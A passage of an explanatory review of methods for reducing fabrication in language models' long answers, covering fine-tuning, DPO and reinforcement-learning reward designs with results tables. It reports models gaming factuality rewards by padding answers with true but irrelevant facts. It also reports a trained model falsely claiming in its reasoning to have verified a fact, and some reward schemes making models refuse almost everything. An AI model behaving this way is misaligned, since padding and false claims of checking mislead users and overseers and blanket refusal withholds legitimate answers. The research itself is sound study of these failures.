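Lin and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 70B, using 3,200 instructions. Precision on biographies was 49.5%, up from 44.7% with SFT on human answers alone. Unsupported claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per answer, while supported ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. Precision hardly changed on FAVA, another set of factual questions.

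Further preference training, on pairs chosen only for helpfulness, made the model trained on human answers write longer biographies, with 24.6 supported and 35.0 unsupported claims. The complete FLAME method also uses pairs chosen for precision, and its biographies had 25.9 supported and 28.5 unsupported claims. A judge model preferred FLAME's answers to those of the standard method 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy didn't make the answers less helpful. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the standard method produced a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME produced a shorter one.

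Still, the original Llama 2 70B, given five worked examples in its prompt, was more precise on biographies than any of these versions. Its precision was 53.1%, with 15.3 supported and 13.5 unsupported claims. Training added more unsupported claims than supported ones.

### Teaching the facts first

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, take the opposite approach. They let the answers contain unfamiliar facts but teach the model those facts beforehand. Their method, PREREQ-TUNE, uses LoRA modules, which are small sets of additional weights that a developer can train, attach and remove without changing the original model. For biographies, it works as follows:

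1. GPT-4 invents people and writes biographies of them, and the researchers split these into single statements and paraphrase each one several times.
2. They train a knowledge module on these statements.
3. They freeze the knowledge module and train a skill module to write biographies that contain the same facts.
4. They remove the knowledge module, so only the original model and the skill module remain.

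During the third step, the model has every fact it must state, so it doesn't need to learn to guess. To strengthen the link between facts and answers, Liu and colleagues make several knowledge modules about the same people. One might contain only the birth year of an invented person, Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. The request for a biography is the same each time, but the correct answer contains only the facts in the attached module.

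The tests of PREREQ-TUNE used Llama 3 8B. The long-form tests covered real people and medical subjects, although the training had used only invented ones. For short questions, the training used a mix of real and invented facts.

| Training | Precision, biographies | Claims per biography | Precision, medical answers | Accuracy, short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on real answers | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
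| SFT on real subjects the model knows | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| SFT on the model's own answers (FLAME) | 30.3% | 18.2 | 67.9% | Not tested |
| SFT on the invented data alone | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| PREREQ-TUNE | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. Both models learned to write biographies of the same invented people, but without the knowledge modules, precision on real people was only 15.4%. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar facts in detailed training answers make a model less accurate, although it doesn't show whether the model learned to guess or forgot what it knew.

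PREREQ-TUNE's biographies were shorter than those from ordinary SFT. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7.2 supported and 8.8 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 6.8 and 14.0 for SFT, so the improvement came mostly from making fewer unsupported claims. Liu and colleagues also trained models to write biographies of different lengths, and PREREQ-TUNE was still the most precise when the number of claims was similar.

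Simpler remedies worked less well in their experiments. Restricting SFT to subjects familiar to the model helped with biographies but not with medical answers or short questions. Training on the model's own answers did slightly worse than ordinary SFT on both long-form tasks. This conflicts with the improvement reported in FLAME, though FLAME used different models and training data.

To check that the skill module relies on stored facts, Liu and colleagues built two new knowledge modules that contradicted each other. In one, an invented person called Mira Telka was an astrophysicist, and in the other, an architect. When one of these modules was attached, the model's answers to questions about such people matched it about 95% of the time. With neither attached, the model did no better than one that had never seen invented data.

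### Showing a model how to leave things out

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the Meta study with the Bellevue example, also trains a model on its own answers, but first shows the model how to handle doubtful details. The researchers wrote two examples of a model reasoning about its memory before answering, and put them in the prompt that produced the training answers.

One example is about the 1886 Haymarket Riot in Chicago. The reasoning doesn't establish whether two or six people died at a factory the day before, so the answer says that police killed "several people". The answer omits the rally's uncertain starting time, perhaps 7:30 pm. The reasoning gives attendance as 1,500 to 3,000, while the answer says less than 3,000 and notes that estimates vary. The answer replaces a doubtful number with a vaguer statement if the fact matters to the story, and omits it if the detail is minor.

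The other example is about Pech Merle, a prehistoric cave in France. The reasoning includes the cave's discovery by three teenagers in 1922 but mixes up their names, so the answer mentions the teenagers without naming them. The answer also leaves out bison, because the reasoning shows uncertainty about whether the paintings include any.

But the Pech Merle answer doesn't always follow its own method. It states that the cave admits 700 visitors a day, a number that doesn't appear in the reasoning. The reasoning also includes a plan to mention UNESCO recognition only if the cave has it, but doesn't establish whether it does. The answer then wrongly includes Pech Merle in the World Heritage listing for the Vézère Valley, which covers sites in a different valley. This demonstration is meant to teach caution, but a model that imitates it could learn to add unchecked facts after careful-looking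 reasoning. The prompt's final request for as many specific details as possible also encourages this.

### Choosing the most precise answers

With these examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each of the 3,000 questions set aside for SFT. VeriScore measured their precision, and the most precise answer to each question became the training target. Because the model wrote the answers itself, they should contain few facts that are new to it. But choosing by precision alone favours short, cautious answers.

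For DPO, the researchers again collected ten answers to each question, this time from the 4,000 questions set aside for RL. They paired the answers with the largest difference in precision, provided that the difference was greater than 0.1 (ten percentage points) and the lengths differed by at most 10%. About 3,700 questions yielded such a pair. DPO then minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(a)/P₀(a)) − log(P(b)/P₀(b))])

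where a is the more precise answer and b the less precise one. P is an answer's probability under the model in training, and P₀ its probability under the reference model, usually the model before DPO. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference.

This formula doesn't measure truth, so training also reinforces any other feature that the preferred answers tend to share. More precise answers tend to be shorter because they contain fewer false statements, so without the limit on length, the model could reduce its loss by learning to write less. With the limit, the researchers trained it on pairs in which length did little to distinguish the better answer from the worse one.

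They tested the models on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

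SFT raised the answers' precision but removed about a quarter of the supported claims, as one would expect if the selection favoured short answers. DPO raised precision further and restored the lost detail, so limiting the length difference seems to have worked. But the judge then preferred the original model's answers in most comparisons, even though they contained far more errors.

The problem is clearest on the hard questions in FACTORY, where DPO raised precision from 26.6% to 50.9% and the number of supported claims from 7.1 to 16.4, while the win rate fell from 54.9% to 30.1%. A small model could hardly have learned that many facts about obscure subjects by training on its own answers. It may have replaced specific claims with true but less relevant ones, as the researchers observed in some of their RL experiments. This is a guess, because they don't report a similar analysis of the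 DPO answers. Neither the precision score nor the length limit would have prevented this substitution.

### When the training answers contain no refusals

Obeso and colleagues filtered refusals out of some of the data for their detector. The missing refusals could matter much more if another developer used such answers as SFT targets. None of these training studies compares the same long answers with and without refusals, so the likely effects can only be inferred.

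If the developer deletes each refused question along with its refusal, the training data lose many of the questions that the model can't answer. This could help, since Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown facts prevents most of the harm from long training. But the model would see no examples of abstaining, and it might abstain less often than before.

The outlook is worse if the developer repeats a question until the model answers, or takes answers from a model that rarely refuses, because the unfamiliar questions then stay in the data with guesses as their targets. According to the blind-guess account, a model trained on these answers should respond to new unfamiliar questions with similar guesses. Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment supports this prediction, although its targets were true answers that the model didn't know.

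Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Over all questions, it was therefore right 36% of the time and wrong 22% of the time, while the model trained on the real answers was right 43% of the time and wrong 57%. Longer training didn't reduce the accuracy of the "I don't know" model on the questions it answered.

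Invented facts make it easier to train a model to refuse the right questions. In an extension of PREREQ-TUNE, Liu and colleagues left some facts about invented people out of the knowledge module and used "I don't know" as the target for questions about them. They didn't have to estimate what the model knew, because it couldn't have learned those facts elsewhere. Their model wrongly abstained on 33.6% of the questions it could answer, compared with 35.5% for a model trained to abstain on real questions. It correctly abstained on 85.6% of the questions it couldn't answer, almost the same as the other model.

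These experiments all used short answers, which a model can give or withhold as a whole. In a long answer, it has to omit the doubtful details and keep the rest. Kang and colleagues point out that training answers of this kind are expensive to collect, because each one has to match what the particular model being trained knows.

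## What should reinforcement learning reward when an answer must be both detailed and true?

Online RL has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check an answer, but it has not automatically made them more accurate about facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compares two reasoning models from early 2025, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, with similar models that answer directly. It averages results over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging which model's answer was better.

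| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise than their counterparts on all six sets. QwQ gave more true details but, by a rough calculation, also made about twice as many unsupported claims. R1 gave fewer true details. GPT-4o still preferred both reasoning models' answers, so a judge's preference can't be the only reward if the aim is to reduce fabrication.

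The Meta researchers suspect that the RL training of such models focused on math and programming and neglected factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that errors may build up over a long chain of thought. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, or whether the gap persists in the reasoning models of 2026, whose developers may have changed what they reward.

### A reward in three parts

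For their own training, the Meta researchers combined three measures into one score:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

VeriScore counts the supported claims (F) and all claims (T). The first term is close to precision, and the added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, but each further claim adds less than the one before. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the influence of the detail term and the judge's verdict. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

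The judge is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generates its own answer to the question and then assesses whether the new answer is better. This avoided running another model, but it also means that relevance depends on the judgments of a model with 8 billion parameters.

VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for online RL because it requires a score for every answer the model writes. The researchers ran VeriScore's steps in parallel on 32 powerful graphics processors, which cut the time to under five seconds. They used the original version for the final tests.

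The formula determines when a doubtful detail is worth including. With plain precision as the reward, one more claim pays if its probability p of being supported exceeds F/T. The first term lowers this threshold very slightly, to F/(T + 1). With the detail term, the condition becomes

p > [F/(T + 1)] / [1 + λ × (T + 2) × log((F + 2)/(F + 1))]

If an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and the reward has no detail term, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 73% likely to be supported. With the detail term, using natural logarithms, that threshold falls to 72% at λ = 0.01 and 65% at λ = 0.1. Rewarding detail therefore makes weaker guesses worthwhile, but not wild ones at these weights.

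The threshold also rises as the model improves, so a guess that raised the reward early in training can lower it later. The threshold is about 50% for the original Llama model's average answer and about 71% for the average answer after training, which has 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported claims.

The judge's verdict can outweigh several errors. With μ = 0.1, changing a loss into a win adds 0.1 to the reward. In the example with 40 claims, adding six false claims lowers the reward by slightly less than that, so the total would still rise if those claims led the judge to prefer the answer. The formula also counts every supported claim equally, so "in the nineteenth century" adds as much as "1871" and is less likely to be wrong.

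### What each part contributes

The researchers trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on. The results are again averages over the six question sets, and the win rate compares each trained model with the original.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
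| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this experiment, rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, although *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that such a reward leads to short answers. The number fell from 23.5 to 17.5 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 30.0 after reinforcement learning with the precision reward.

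If 56% of the claims in an answer are true, adding any claim that is more than 56% likely to be true raises the answer's expected precision. General statements about a subject are almost always true, so a model can raise its precision by adding them as well as by removing doubtful claims.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point to a second reason. At a fixed precision, F/(T + 1) increases with the number of claims. An answer with three supported claims out of four scores 0.60, while one with 30 out of 40 scores 0.73. The added 1 discourages very short answers, since one correct claim alone scores only 0.5. Its effect is tiny once an answer has dozens of claims, so it probably explains little of the increase.

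A model can state safe facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the Meta researchers asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model described him as an immigration attorney, acknowledged that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. This answer is excellent by the first two terms of the reward, even though almost none of it is about Wildes.

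The same problem explains why precision and detail both rose, even though rewarding detail would be expected to lower precision. Meanwhile, the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found more general statements in the answers that were true but less relevant to the question, and this kind of padding raises both precision and detail.

Adding the judge reversed the fall in the win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers present this model, trained on precision and relevance, as their main result. Its published gain of 23% in supported claims came without any explicit reward for detail. When they restored the detail term with λ = 0.1, the answers had 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones. About 71% of the additional claims were supported, but the judge again preferred the original model's answers more often than not.

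The main model was barely more precise than the DPO model (68.1% compared with 67.8%), but its answers had more supported claims and a much higher win rate when judged by GPT-4o (54.4% compared with 37.8%). Part of this difference comes from the reward rather than the training method, because the researchers chose the DPO pairs by precision alone. A model trained with online RL on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%. Switching to online RL therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement in win rate, and adding the relevance term to the reward accounts for the rest.

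Results varied widely between question sets. On LongFact, precision reached 79.4% and the win rate 65.2%. In biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported. On the hard questions in FACTORY, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was only 47.1%. As with DPO, some of the additional claims are probably true but barely relevant to the question. A single judge's vote, with a weight of 0.1, seems to have limited this padding but not stopped it.

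### The Bellevue answer after training

The trained model's answer about Bellevue is plainer than the original, but it still gives the hospital's street address and founding year, 1736. It drops the original's false founding date, April 26, 1738, and its invented founder, although the paper lists the year of establishment itself among the omitted details. It also leaves out the number of emergency visits and simply describes the emergency department as one of the busiest in New York.

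Some of the remaining text is filler, such as the repeated address and the sentences about the hospital's rich history and continuing importance. The answer's claim that Bellevue contributed to developing insulin coma therapy is at best loosely worded, since the psychiatrist Manfred Sakel developed that treatment in Europe.

The model's reasoning is less reassuring than its final answer. After stating the address in its reasoning, the model writes that it should be correct, "as I've verified it before". The model had no search engine and had verified nothing. It had learned to write sentences that look like checking, and VeriScore computed the reward from the final answer only, so false statements in the reasoning were not penalized. Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment showed that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce such statements.

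### An independent attempt

All these results come from one small model, and no person checked the answers. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final precision figures. The researchers ran it with a different model for each purpose, but the trained model could still have learned to score well on VeriScore's general method without becoming more accurate. They also had a larger Llama model rate how helpful the reasoning was. It gave nearly every chain of thought nine out of ten, and the researchers left these ratings out of their main results because the model might not be able to judge helpfulness.

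Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others. Their version of the Meta training raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and on the everyday questions in AlpacaFact from 61.9% to 64.7%. The number of supported claims fell on both, from 12.1 to 10.9 and from 20.0 to 18.1. But they ran 400 training steps, a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their result shows that a shorter training run on fewer weights achieves little, but it doesn't refute the published result.

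Their finding about relevance matters more for reward design. In 36% of the biographies from the model they trained this way, some claims were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the request. When they removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. Any such filter makes mistakes, as critics of SAFE's relevance check have pointed out, but a gain of a few points in precision could still come entirely from padding.

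### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tests its all-or-nothing reward, which only an error-free answer can earn, on Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers took real questions from WildChat and collected up to ten web pages for each one before training. During training, a program selects the passages most similar to the model's answer, and a larger Qwen model checks the answer for contradictions with them. Checking the whole answer at once, instead of splitting it into claims, made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

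The checker penalises claims that contradict the collected pages, but not claims that the pages don't support. Suppose the pages list Robert Munro as the builder of the Orrin lighthouse. An answer that names Thomas Vail as the builder gets no points, but one that invents a lighthouse keeper whom no page mentions can get the full point. VeriScore would mark the keeper as unsupported. The checker is therefore less likely than VeriScore to penalise obscure facts, whether they are true or invented.

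For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. DPO reduced it to 66.9%, and RL with a VeriScore reward reduced it to 51.7%. The paper also gives 61.9% as the original model's rate, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the starting point. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. When the researchers allowed the model to answer "I don't know" to short questions, its rate of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and it mostly kept its accuracy when they asked for its best guess.

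The all-or-nothing rule could have taught the model to write one safe sentence. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities discouraged this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any general test dropped by more than 10%.

On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the VeriScore reward. The 22.8% drop exceeds the stopping limit, so the rule apparently didn't protect both models in the same way. The VeriScore reward in this comparison also seems to have lacked the relevance term that preserved the win rate in the Meta experiment.

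Wang and colleagues also give one point only if every claim in a long answer is supported. They subtract up to 0.2 for formatting errors. For lack of information, they subtract 0.2 from a bare but sufficient answer, 0.1 from one with some additional information, and nothing from a comprehensive one.

These rewards still favour short answers. A bare answer that is certain to be correct earns 0.8. A comprehensive answer earns 1 if everything in it is supported and 0 otherwise, so it is better only if it is more than 80% likely to be entirely correct. If it adds ten independent claims to the bare answer, each must be about 98% likely to be correct.

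The results match this calculation. On biographies, Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per answer to 8.0, and accuracy per claim rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. Correct claims per answer therefore rose slightly, from 4.8 to 6.1, while wrong ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. On LongFact, where the model was already 89.9% accurate, it lost about six correct claims per answer and about two wrong ones. A strict reward is much more useful on subjects a model knows poorly than on subjects it knows well. Wang and colleagues tested only 100 questions from each set, but the difference is large.

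The strictness can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, because all its answers to a question may score zero. If 13% of answers are entirely correct, as in the earlier example of 40 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, a group of four will contain both passing and failing answers about 42% of the time. If each claim's likelihood drops to 75%, practically every answer scores zero. Before training, only 1% of the biographies by MiMo-7B, the other model in the study, were entirely correct. Training raised its accuracy per claim only from 19.1% to 27.2%.

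*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues that partial credit encourages a model to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Wang and colleagues directly compared a partial-credit reward, F/T, with an all-or-nothing reward. F/T did slightly better on accuracy per claim, but its advantage was smaller for whole answers. So the evidence doesn't clearly favour either kind of score. How the checker treats missing evidence and what else the reward includes may matter more.

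### Paying for the number of claims

Wang and colleagues noticed that their models were avoiding errors by saying less, so they tried two replacements for the penalty on uninformative answers. In one, a judge model compared each answer with one from the original model and rewarded the more informative answer, regardless of accuracy. This didn't increase the number of claims. They suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many fabrications that the judge preferred the shorter ones anyway.

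The other replacement was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. It made the answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy on all three sets of long questions. An invented date raises this ratio as much as a true one does, because the ratio counts all claims, whereas the detail term in the Meta reward counts only supported ones.

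*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Baidu, includes a similar test. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on FActScore alone and on FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims. Adding the second reward raised recall on LongFact from 40.6% to 65.2% and lowered precision only from 78.0% to 75.7%. On LongWiki, recall rose from 47.2% to 61.6%, but precision fell from 64.7% to 56.8%. Rewarding the number of claims can therefore lower precision a little or a lot, depending on how many more facts the model reliably knows.

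### A checklist of facts the model knows

The Baidu study's own method, KLCF, rewards a model for stating facts it could already produce before RL. To find these facts, the original model answers each question eight times, and software splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The confirmed claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The researchers also use the confirmed and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates how likely a new claim is to be true without using outside sources.

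The main part of the reward has three components:

1. recall, the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly
2. precision on the checklist, the share of checklist facts it states correctly out of those it addresses at all
3. truthfulness, the average score that the truthfulness model gives to the answer's claims

Smaller terms discourage overlong and badly written answers. The checklist is a practical solution to the unknown total because it lists only what this model has shown it can say correctly about Bellevue, rather than everything one could say. Correct facts about immigration law earn no credit on the checklist when the question is about Leon Wildes.

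The following results are for the 14-billion-parameter model, trained without an SFT stage. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each version with the original model.

| Reward | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | FACTORY win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
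| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

As in the Meta experiment, the judge rated the most precise model's answers lowest. The checklist alone produced answers that the judge rated highly but that were hardly more accurate. The high win rates look less impressive given that the opposing model had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

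Training this model on FActScore alone lowered recall on LongWiki from 66.1% to 53.2%, but raised it slightly on LongFact and FACTORY. These results are more mixed than the study's claim that rewards based on FActScore consistently sacrifice recall. They agree with the Meta finding that a precision reward doesn't always shorten answers.

KLCF's advantage over simply counting claims is also modest. In tests that started from an SFT model, KLCF was more precise than FActScore plus a claim count on LongWiki (59.7% vs. 56.8%), LongFact (78.3% vs. 75.7%) and FACTORY (38.3% vs. 36.1%), but its F1 on FACTORY was slightly lower (24.2% vs. 24.7%).

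One practical benefit is speed. Computing the reward takes about two seconds per answer, compared with almost 11 for VeriScore on the same equipment, and needs no searches. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model takes about 20 hours, once. (Rewards read from a model's internal activations avoid searches too.)

The method is weak at catching made-up details about obscure subjects. Its truthfulness model is trained on claims that Wikipedia confirms or refutes, and the researchers leave out claims that Wikipedia has too little information about. A claim about an invented hospital administrator would usually be left out, so the training data contains few examples of this kind of fabrication.

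### Necessary as well as true

Checklists can also come from outside the model, as in rubric-based RL, where a language model lists the points a good answer to each question should cover. The reward is the weighted share of points covered, so it measures only recall. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reward can fail badly and adds a precision term, in a method called FORK.

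FORK divides an answer into units of about one sentence. A grader, itself a language model, decides which units help to cover which points. Each point has one credit, which the units that address it share equally. If two sentences both give the year in which the Orrin lighthouse was built, each gets half a credit, so repetition dilutes the credit. A sentence that serves several points collects credit from each. The grader then sets a minimum for the answer, and units below it count as unnecessary. Precision here is the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines it with recall:

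reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

This formula is the same as F1 when β is 1, and a larger β gives recall more weight. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers to 1,391 other questions.

| Reward | Recall | Precision (necessary and correct) | Length relative to the original | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
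| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage of points | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

After training with the standard reward, the model wrote almost four times as much and covered more of the points, but GPT-5.4 preferred the original model's answers nearly every time. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage at less than half the length. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, FORK's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for the standard reward.

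Adding "be necessary" and "be factually correct" to the list of points barely helped, with a win rate of 4.3%. A model can fail those two items and make up the loss on others. In the FORK formula, low precision limits the reward however high recall is. A plain average of precision and recall also did worse, because recall dropped to 26.2% and precision made up for it.

FORK is better evidence about padding than about fabrication. Its precision of 53.2% combines necessity and truth, so it doesn't show how many statements were false. The grader judges correctness from its own knowledge, without retrieved evidence. On a sample of answers, its correctness verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority view of three leading models from 2026, and its necessity verdicts at only 0.53. In separate ratings of factual correctness, FORK's answers scored well above those from the coverage rewards but about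 the same as the original model's, so FORK mostly prevented the damage that a recall reward does.

### Questions without an answer

All these rewards concern questions that have an answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how models trained with standard RL respond to questions that have none. They wrote mathematical problems with missing or ambiguous information, where the right response is to point out the flaw. Standard RL could reduce a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, most of the appropriate refusals returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This supports the Meta researchers' suspicion about reasoning models, since a model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for declining.

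Wang and colleagues, who also mixed in unanswerable mathematical problems, set the reward for short answers at 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore earns more on average than refusing if the guess is more than 10% likely to be correct. Even this low threshold had a large effect. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on unanswerable mathematical problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

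MiMo became more cautious in the first 40 training steps, when its wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply. Its accuracy rose noticeably only after that.

A higher reward for refusing can make a model refuse too often. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only if the model's chance of being correct is above two-thirds. When Amatya and colleagues used the published learning rate or skipped the SFT stage, the model refused almost everything. The version that KnowRL's developers released declines most SimpleQA questions, and its score rises partly because the metric excludes refusals.

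Learned caution can carry over from short questions to long ones. Wang and colleagues read the biographies and found that the trained Qwen model had refused about 30% of the requests and MiMo about 20%. Their measure of whole-answer accuracy counts a refusal as correct, so part of the improvement on it comes from answers that contain no facts.

The caution also depended on the prompt. In a further experiment, only half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, it recognised none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation.

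## Can a model give a less exact answer instead of an invented one?

Refusing a whole request because of one doubtful detail is excessive. Suppose someone asks for a biography of the aviator Amelia Earhart, and the model has good evidence about her career but not her date of birth. It could state a date anyway, hedge ("probably 24 July 1897"), leave the date out, or decline to write the biography. It could also give a less exact answer that is more likely to be true, such as "born in 1897".

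A hedge gives the model's best guess with a warning, but if the guess is wrong, the false date is still in the answer. Leaving the date out removes the error, and also removes anything the model could have correctly said about when she was born. A broader statement keeps some of that information. The table below uses invented confidences to show how a model might choose between four versions of the answer.

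| Version | Confidence | Thresholds at which the model would use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 1897 | 55% | Below 55% |
| July 1897 | 70% | From 55% to just under 70% |
| 1897 | 92% | From 70% to just under 92% |
| The late 1890s | 98% | From 92% to just under 98% |

The rule is to use the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, so at 85% the model would write "born in 1897". Confidence shouldn't fall as the versions get broader, because anyone born on 24 July 1897 was also born in 1897. If the model divides its probability among several dates in that year, it can be confident about the year without being confident about any one date.

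Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, so a threshold of 85% removes a correct date from the answer. A threshold of 50% would keep the date, but it would also keep details with a confidence of 55%, and nearly half of those would be false even if the confidences were accurate.

### Questions with several correct answers

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. A test that accepts only the full date would also have marked the answer "1958" as wrong.

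To give credit for such answers, Yona and colleagues took 12,452 questions from an existing collection and had a Google model, PaLM 2-L, write broader answers to each. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, and a second score measures how informative it is:

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

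Here i is the level of the match, with 1 for the most exact answer, and λ sets how quickly the credit shrinks. If λ is 0.5, the three answers about Fiona Lewis earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

They also tested a method called DRAG for producing broader answers. They have the model answer the same question several times, then use another prompt to find what the answers have in common. The three dates for Bils would become "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the result is "I don't know".

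With ordinary prompting, PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two models tested, got 50% of the questions wrong. DRAG and prompts that allowed "I don't know" both reduced this to 35–37%. But the model declined to answer about 20% of the questions when the prompt allowed it to, compared with 7% under DRAG. DRAG instead raised the share of correct but less specific answers from about 5% to 20%.

By subtraction, exact correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG also gave broader answers to some questions that the model would have answered exactly and correctly. On these figures, DRAG gives more information than ordinary prompting only if a broader answer is worth at least about half as much as an exact one.

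Broader answers helped most with obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, the share of exact answers fell steeply, but with DRAG the share of correct answers, whether exact or broad, levelled off. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that models have coarse information about rare subjects, but they acknowledge that broad answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" just because a name sounds Russian, and the score can't separate such guesses from stored facts.

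### Broadening the claims in a long answer

A biography contains dozens of facts, and its author model may have good evidence for some and little for others. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, therefore apply the threshold rule to each claim separately. Their method, Selective Abstraction, works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer as usual.
2. The same model splits the answer into atomic claims.
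3. It gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 100, with a short explanation.
4. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of broader versions, each of which should follow from the one before, and gives every version a confidence. The last option is to drop the claim.
5. The most specific version above the threshold replaces the original claim.
6. The model turns the selected claims back into fluent text, without adding facts.

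Most of these steps seem reliable. Goren and colleagues inspected 582 broadening steps by hand and judged 96.2% valid. In a separate check, judge models rated 95.6% of the selected claims as fully preserved in the final text and only 0.2% as distorted.

The evaluation uses two measures. Risk is the share of claims that evidence doesn't support, or 1 − F/T in the earlier notation. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains:

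coverage = information in the revised answer / information in the original answer

To calculate the information in a claim, Goren and colleagues count how many things the claim could be true of:

information = 1 − log(n) / log(N)

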